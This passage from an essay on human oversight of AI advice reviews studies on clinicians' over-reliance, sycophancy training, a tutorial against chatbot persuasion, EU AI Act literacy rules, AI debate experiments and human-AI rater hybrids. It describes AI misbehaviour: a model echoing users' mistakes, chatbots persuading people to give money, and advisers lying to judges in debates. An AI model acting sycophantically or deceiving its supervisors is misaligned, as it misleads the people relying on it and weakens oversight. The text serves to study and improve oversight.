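Other displays have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Written explanations may work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a standard answer from a language model or a list of possible diagnoses brought no significant improvement over working without AI, but an answer that explained the reasoning behind the diagnosis helped physicians notice and correct errors.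 Physicians can compare specific steps in the reasoning with the patient's findings, whereas a highlighted area shows only which part of the image influenced the software's output.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. The model cited sources for its answers, and their effect is clearest where the physician and the model disagreed.

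| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer after being wrong alone | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 92% | 35% |

On these disagreements, when no citation supported the advice, the physicians overrode 66% of correct advice and 92% of wrong advice, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0. With a supporting citation, they overrode 23% of correct advice and 35% of wrong advice, for a d′ of about 0.35. Citations made the physicians much more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their ability to tell the two apart seems to have fallen too.

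These figures describe what convinced the physicians, but they don't prove that adding citations would have the same effect. The supporting citations were not randomly assigned, and the participants themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so a physician who already found an answer plausible may have judged its source more generously. Still, a hospital that adds citations to help its doctors check the AI should find out whether the doctors open the sources or only feel reassured by seeing them.

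### Deciding before seeing the advice

With cognitive forcing, the program hides the AI's recommendation until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis. She can then compare the two and revise hers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes getting users to consider the evidence for themselves as a main approach to reducing over-reliance, and cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing as an example.

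Sensemaking theory supports having doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice, because they then have an expectation that the advice can contradict. This is consistent with the finding that tutors discriminated better before they saw the AI's labels.

The method works only as well as the doctor's first answer. If she can diagnose the condition, her disagreement is good evidence that the AI is wrong. If she is guessing, she will disagree with right and wrong advice about equally often, and the extra step takes time without making her better at telling them apart.

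Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also make people stubborn. The people in Berger and colleagues' data decided first, and they mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI was right. Deciding first probably helps most where people tend to accept the AI's advice uncritically, and probably does harm where they trust themselves too much.

*AI Consilium* also summarises a randomised trial that Everett and colleagues published in 2026, in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. So doctors who form their own view first can still benefit from AI. But an average over all cases can't show whether forming their own view first makes them better at resisting the AI's errors.

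### When the adviser copies its supervisor

Forming a first opinion has another drawback if the supervisor shares it with the AI, because the AI may be sycophantic. If a doctor writes "I think this is a urinary infection, do you agree?" and she is wrong, the AI may agree and give better arguments for the mistake than she had.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether training can prevent this. They recruited 60 people with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. The participants imagined themselves in a survival situation, ranked items by importance, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final one. Each person did two such tasks before the training and two after, and the researchers compared the rankings with those of experts.

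The AI's advice depended on people's first lists, which contained an average of 2.2 items that were not among the experts' choices. People with more of these wrong items got advice with more wrong items in it, and the more of their errors the AI repeated, the worse their final rankings were.

Everyone then watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily. A second video gave the control group five general tips for writing clear prompts. The other group learned to watch for sycophancy and got five tips for countering it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism and evidence.

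The special training reduced the odds that the AI would rank a wrong item exactly where the user had, by 74% relative to the control group. But the AI was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere, and people's final rankings did not improve. For example, if someone stranded in a desert wrongly ranked a compass first, the AI might move it to third after the training, where it would still take the place of something more useful.

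Some of the 74% may not be due to the training. On a related measure, the AI had agreed more with the trained group's wrong rankings to begin with, and unusually high values tend to fall when researchers measure again. The experiment also compared special tips with general ones among people who had all heard about sycophancy, so it had no untrained group. Still, it suggests that a supervisor can't rely on clever wording to get an independent opinion. It is safer to write down a first answer where the AI can't see it, or to have the software ask the AI before the user has typed anything.

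### Training people to resist persuasion

Another experiment tested whether understanding how language models work makes people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial called LLMimic in which the learner plays the part of a model in training. The learner first predicts the next word of a text, then imitates sample answers, and finally chooses which of two acceptable replies earns the higher reward. A wrong choice worsens the learner's score, and a short explanation follows each question. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotion, credibility and personal details to persuade.

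In the experiment, 274 Americans did the tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. It asked some to donate to Save the Children, tried to get money from others for no stated cause, and recommended "featured" hotels to the rest.

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, with an interval from 4% to 65%. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would have been. Trained participants also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 against 51.4 in the control group. Unlike many evaluations of AI literacy training, this one measured behaviour as well as self-ratings.

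It is harder to say whether behaviour improved. Fewer of the trained people gave money to the chatbot that asked for it without a reason, but fewer also donated to the charity, which looks like more caution in general. Fan and colleagues see signs of discernment in the amounts. Among people who gave anything, the trained group gave more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these comparisons leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial affected who refused, so the people left in the two groups may have differed in generosity from the start.

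None of the three situations has a right answer the way a diagnosis does. A person may have good reasons not to donate, and a featured hotel may be the best choice. The experiment is good evidence that a short tutorial changes what people do when an AI pushes them. To show that the tutorial helps people supervise an AI adviser, researchers would have to give it to people who then receive both right and wrong advice.

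### What European law now requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, on AI literacy, deals with training. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and to deployers, who use them in their work, whatever the level of risk. According to *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

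An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this article. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from the German learning platform AI Campus, an organisation no longer has to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

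The duty to assign trained overseers to high-risk systems now starts later, on 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. The guide lists no amendments to the content of the oversight rules.

Those rules also require providers, under Article 14, to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

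The old Article 4 presupposed that training could bring staff to a sufficient level of AI literacy and that an employer could tell when it had. The new version requires only that employers try. A 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers would presumably count, even though physicians who had taken one still did much worse when the advice contained errors. An employer can therefore comply without finding out whether its staff can recognise a wrong recommendation.

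Article 14 rests on a different assumption, that people who know about automation bias are better protected against it. The evidence for this is weak. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study knew the alerts could be wrong, but most still followed the false ones. But because the article concerns design, a provider could do more than warn users. It could show them a rating from other models, or hide the system's recommendation until they have answered.

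The amendment also asks the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states, to develop recommendations and common objectives for AI literacy. The Board could recommend that employers test staff on a mix of right and wrong advice before and after a course. The results would begin to provide the comparison that the trials in Lahore lack.

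## Debate judges: supervising an adviser who knows more

The training methods described so far assume that the supervisor could in principle recognise the error. The spacecraft operators had their readings, and the doctors in Pakistan had each patient's history and their own medical knowledge. But an AI adviser may draw on thousands of pages that its supervisor will never read, and the supervisor may then be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

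In a debate, two AI advisers defend different answers to the same question and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge who knows less than either of them decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, which would be rewarded for convincing the judge. They hoped the systems would learn to tell the truth, because they assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

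In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the example of someone who asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The person might never have thought of the passport, but can easily judge whether two weeks is soon enough.

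### Superforecasters and superjudges

Irving and Askell asked whether people judge well enough for debate to work, and whether training could make them better at it. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Judges who correct a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than they would alone, but those who like to hear their bias confirmed would reward the debater who plays to it. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though Irving and Askell admitted that the threshold was just an intuition.

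Irving and Askell took hope from Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Some amateurs in his project predicted world events better than many professionals, and stayed good at it for years. Their skill came from particular methods and improved with practice. A brief training in probability still helped ordinary forecasters one to two years later. Irving and Askell suggested that researchers might find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Researchers can also drop judges who do badly and avoid using debate for the kinds of question that people judge poorly.

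Forecasters eventually find out whether an event happened, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can settle another way. Judges would have to practise on questions with known answers, then use the skill on questions where they get no such feedback. Irving and Askell listed as an open question whether the skill would carry over. They also worried that human debaters in experiments might be bad at lying, which would make judges look better than they are.

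Researchers tried a few informal debates about computer science. In one, the judge in the room believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged the debate identified the honest debater.

### Three experiments with human judges

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got better results from longer debates between people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested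 members of the public on debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

All three also tested a single adviser, who defended the right answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| | Judges | Feedback on their verdicts | Correct after a debate | Correct after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | After every session | 84% | 74% |
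| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected online workers | On 24 easy practice questions only | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | Members of the public, one session each | None | 58% | 49% |

The last group did much worse, but we can't put that down to their lack of practice, because the questions, the debaters and the judges' starting beliefs also differed.

### Student debaters as judges

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment answered questions about science-fiction stories they had never read. The two debaters had read the story and could quote short passages from it, and the software marked these quotes as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue.

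These judges got more feedback than most supervisors of AI get at work. They saw the correct answer after every debate, met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and competed on a leaderboard. Their score was:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stated 90% confidence lost 0.15 points if right and 3.32 if wrong. At 99%, the losses were 0.01 and 6.64. Exaggerating could therefore save a judge only a fraction of a point but lose them several more, so judges did best on average by stating their real confidence.

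The judges were still overconfident when they felt most certain. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate between people, they were right 88% of the time. When they were less sure, they tended to be right more often than they expected. They also varied in skill. The best two judged 36 debates between them and got all of them right.

Some of the judges' mistakes look easy to correct with training. In a third of the debates they got wrong, the judges had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds. In 38% of those debates, they had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Requiring judges to wait one more round after changing their minds would prevent some of the early stopping without any training.

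The sessions with a single adviser are closer to ordinary supervision, and we can use them to estimate sensitivity. When the adviser was GPT-4, judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers and 26% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. That is far higher than the used-car buyers' 0.31, even though these judges knew nothing about the stories. But they could question the adviser for as long as they liked, and GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

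The judges learned to exploit GPT-4's weakness. One tip from their meetings was to ask it about the other answer, because its reply often revealed that it was lying. Like Linja's rule cards, this tip relies on one system's faults, and it may not work on an adviser that lies better. Other tips were more general, such as asking for the text on either side of a quotation, or confronting the adviser with the best case for the opposite answer.

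Michael and colleagues do not report whether judges became more accurate with practice. They published their debates, so someone could compare each judge's early and late verdicts. But the debaters were practising too, and a judge who improved while facing more skilled dishonest debaters might show no gain in accuracy.

### Online workers without the answers

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story but gave much less feedback. They reasoned that correct answers may be available only for easy questions when people oversee advanced AI. Their 30 recruits spent a week on 24 easy questions, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then a week on 24 hard questions without seeing the correct answers.

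The researchers kept 21 of the 30 judges, choosing those who mostly agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well. They did not select by accuracy, because an overseer of hard questions would have no accuracy scores to use. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This is evidence for Irving and Askell's hope that researchers can find good judges without knowing the answers. The method would fail on a question that misleads most people, because the few judges who answered correctly would score low on agreement.

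To teach the judges to state their confidence accurately, the researchers first scored them during training, but many judges thought they would score best by always claiming maximum confidence. The researchers replaced the scoring system with a one-to-two-hour calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the final test, the judges were somewhat underconfident about debates. On fixed transcripts, they gave verdicts with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Every judge had played the game, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

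The judges also practised for five weeks in seven smaller experiments before the final test. Their accuracy on debates with a fixed transcript stayed between 86% and 92%, but the questions and debaters kept changing, so this is weak evidence about whether they learned. In the final test, the researchers withheld the answers to limit learning.

Combining verdicts had a clearer benefit. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different debate on the question, so some of the gain may have come from the additional arguments. An organisation with several judges could use this method now, while the benefit of training each judge is still unknown.

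### People who start with a false belief

Almost nobody has a prior opinion about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Carro and colleagues therefore chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, on which people could hold false beliefs. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also accept false claims about their history. About half of the participants began with a false belief of this kind. The study had 507 participants in total, divided among debates, single advisers and group discussions.

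Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. The improvement was statistically significant, but random guessing would have given 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The result is clearer evidence that a debate can weaken a false belief than that these judges could find the truth.

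More confident judges were again more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate and judged it alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Taking a vote among several judges brought accuracy to between 62% and 65%. Group discussion added nothing to accuracy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of people's beliefs about COVID-19, found a similar pattern. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a session with a single adviser.

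Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate so that earlier debates could not influence the verdict, but this meant they could not measure the effect of practice. None of the three experiments in the table answers Irving and Askell's question about training, but a trial to answer it would be manageable. Researchers could have two groups judge the same 30 debates, show the correct answers to only one group, and then test both on new questions. If feedback raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, researchers would need about 325 verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and somewhat more if each judge gave several. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts in their final test alone. The test should include debaters from a different AI model, to show whether people had learned to weigh arguments or only to spot one model's lies.

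### Dividing the work between human and AI raters

AI systems can also judge debates, and they have improved quickly. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people scored 88% and the best AI judge scored 76%. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds scored 78.5%, and people scored 70.1%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before it read the debate and 90% afterwards. That comparison is unfair to the human judges, because the researchers deliberately included people with false beliefs. Debate didn't help every AI judge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

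Researchers at Google DeepMind propose combining human and AI raters according to their strengths to assess another AI's answers. In one version, an AI assists the human rater, much as the coloured light from other models assisted doctors in the Lahore trial. In the other, which they call hybridization, the final assessment draws on human and AI ratings according to which is more reliable for the case.

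The second version improves on the AI alone only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they take over. In an invented example, an AI rater assesses 100 answers. It is confident about 80 of them and gets 95% of those right, and it gets 60% of the other 20 right, for a total of 88. A person who gets 75% right on every kind of answer would score 75 alone. If the person takes over only the 20 uncertain cases, the combined score is 76 plus 15, or 91. But if those cases are hard for people too, and the person gets only 55% of them right, the total drops to 87, which is worse than the AI alone.

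The person's average accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the cases that are difficult for the AI. A course for such raters should concentrate on those cases, and an organisation should check whether its staff do better on them. The person no longer has to notice when the AI is unsure, because the software selects which cases to pass on. However, the person never sees the AI's confident mistakes, of which there are four in this example.

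The Google DeepMind researchers see a more lasting role for people in questions of value. An AI may become good at predicting what people want, but they argue that people remain the source of information about human values, which also change over time. They accept that people can describe their values badly, especially under time pressure, so they suggest having carefully selected and trained people discuss a series of questions. An AI would use the discussion to draft principles for its own behaviour. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI would point out where their criticisms contradict what they said before.

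One critic replied that people's conclusions depend too much on what they have read and on the question's framing, so making them more "accurate" is the wrong aim. The critic would rather have AI learn a version of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A good enough AI could also predict what a committee would decide, so the committee would not need to meet.

If the Google DeepMind researchers are right, the skill left to people is noticing when an AI has pursued the wrong goal, even if its facts are correct. This resembles changing goals in Klein's theory of flexecution. It is hard to train with the methods described so far, because there is often no agreed answer to use for correcting the trainee or calculating d′.

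### A checked proof and an understood one

In mathematics, people can confirm that an AI is right without being able to follow its reasoning. Some of the proofs that AI systems find are written in a formal language, so a program called a proof assistant can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows.

But the program checks only the statement someone gave it. Suppose a company wants proof that its software always sorts a list correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in order". Software that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant would accept a proof that it does. A person has to notice that the requirement doesn't say the output must contain the same items as the input. To notice this, they need to understand the statement and its purpose, but not every step in the proof.

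Understanding the proof itself takes much longer. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist in the field, studied the proof closely with the AI model GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. Moshkovitz then gave two talks on the proof and planned a third, two-hour talk to explain its main ideas to other researchers.

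STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its 2027 programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The video shows whether at least one author can say what the result means and why it should hold. It can't establish that a proof is correct, since people can clearly explain a false one.

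Whether a supervisor needs to understand a result or only confirm it depends on the decision. An engineer who only wants to use a theorem can rely on the proof assistant, as long as someone has checked that the formal statement says what the engineer needs. A researcher who wants to adapt the proof's method to a new problem has to understand why it works. A debate gives the judge less than confirmation or understanding. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw about 3.5% of each story and ended up with a probability, which may be enough to choose between two answers but not to notice that both are wrong.

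Doctors have no proof assistant for the claim that a treatment suits a particular patient, so they depend more on understanding. A hospital could borrow the conference's idea and ask doctors to explain, with the AI switched off, why they accepted its recommendation. It would still have to test them on cases with known answers, because a doctor can explain a wrong diagnosis fluently.
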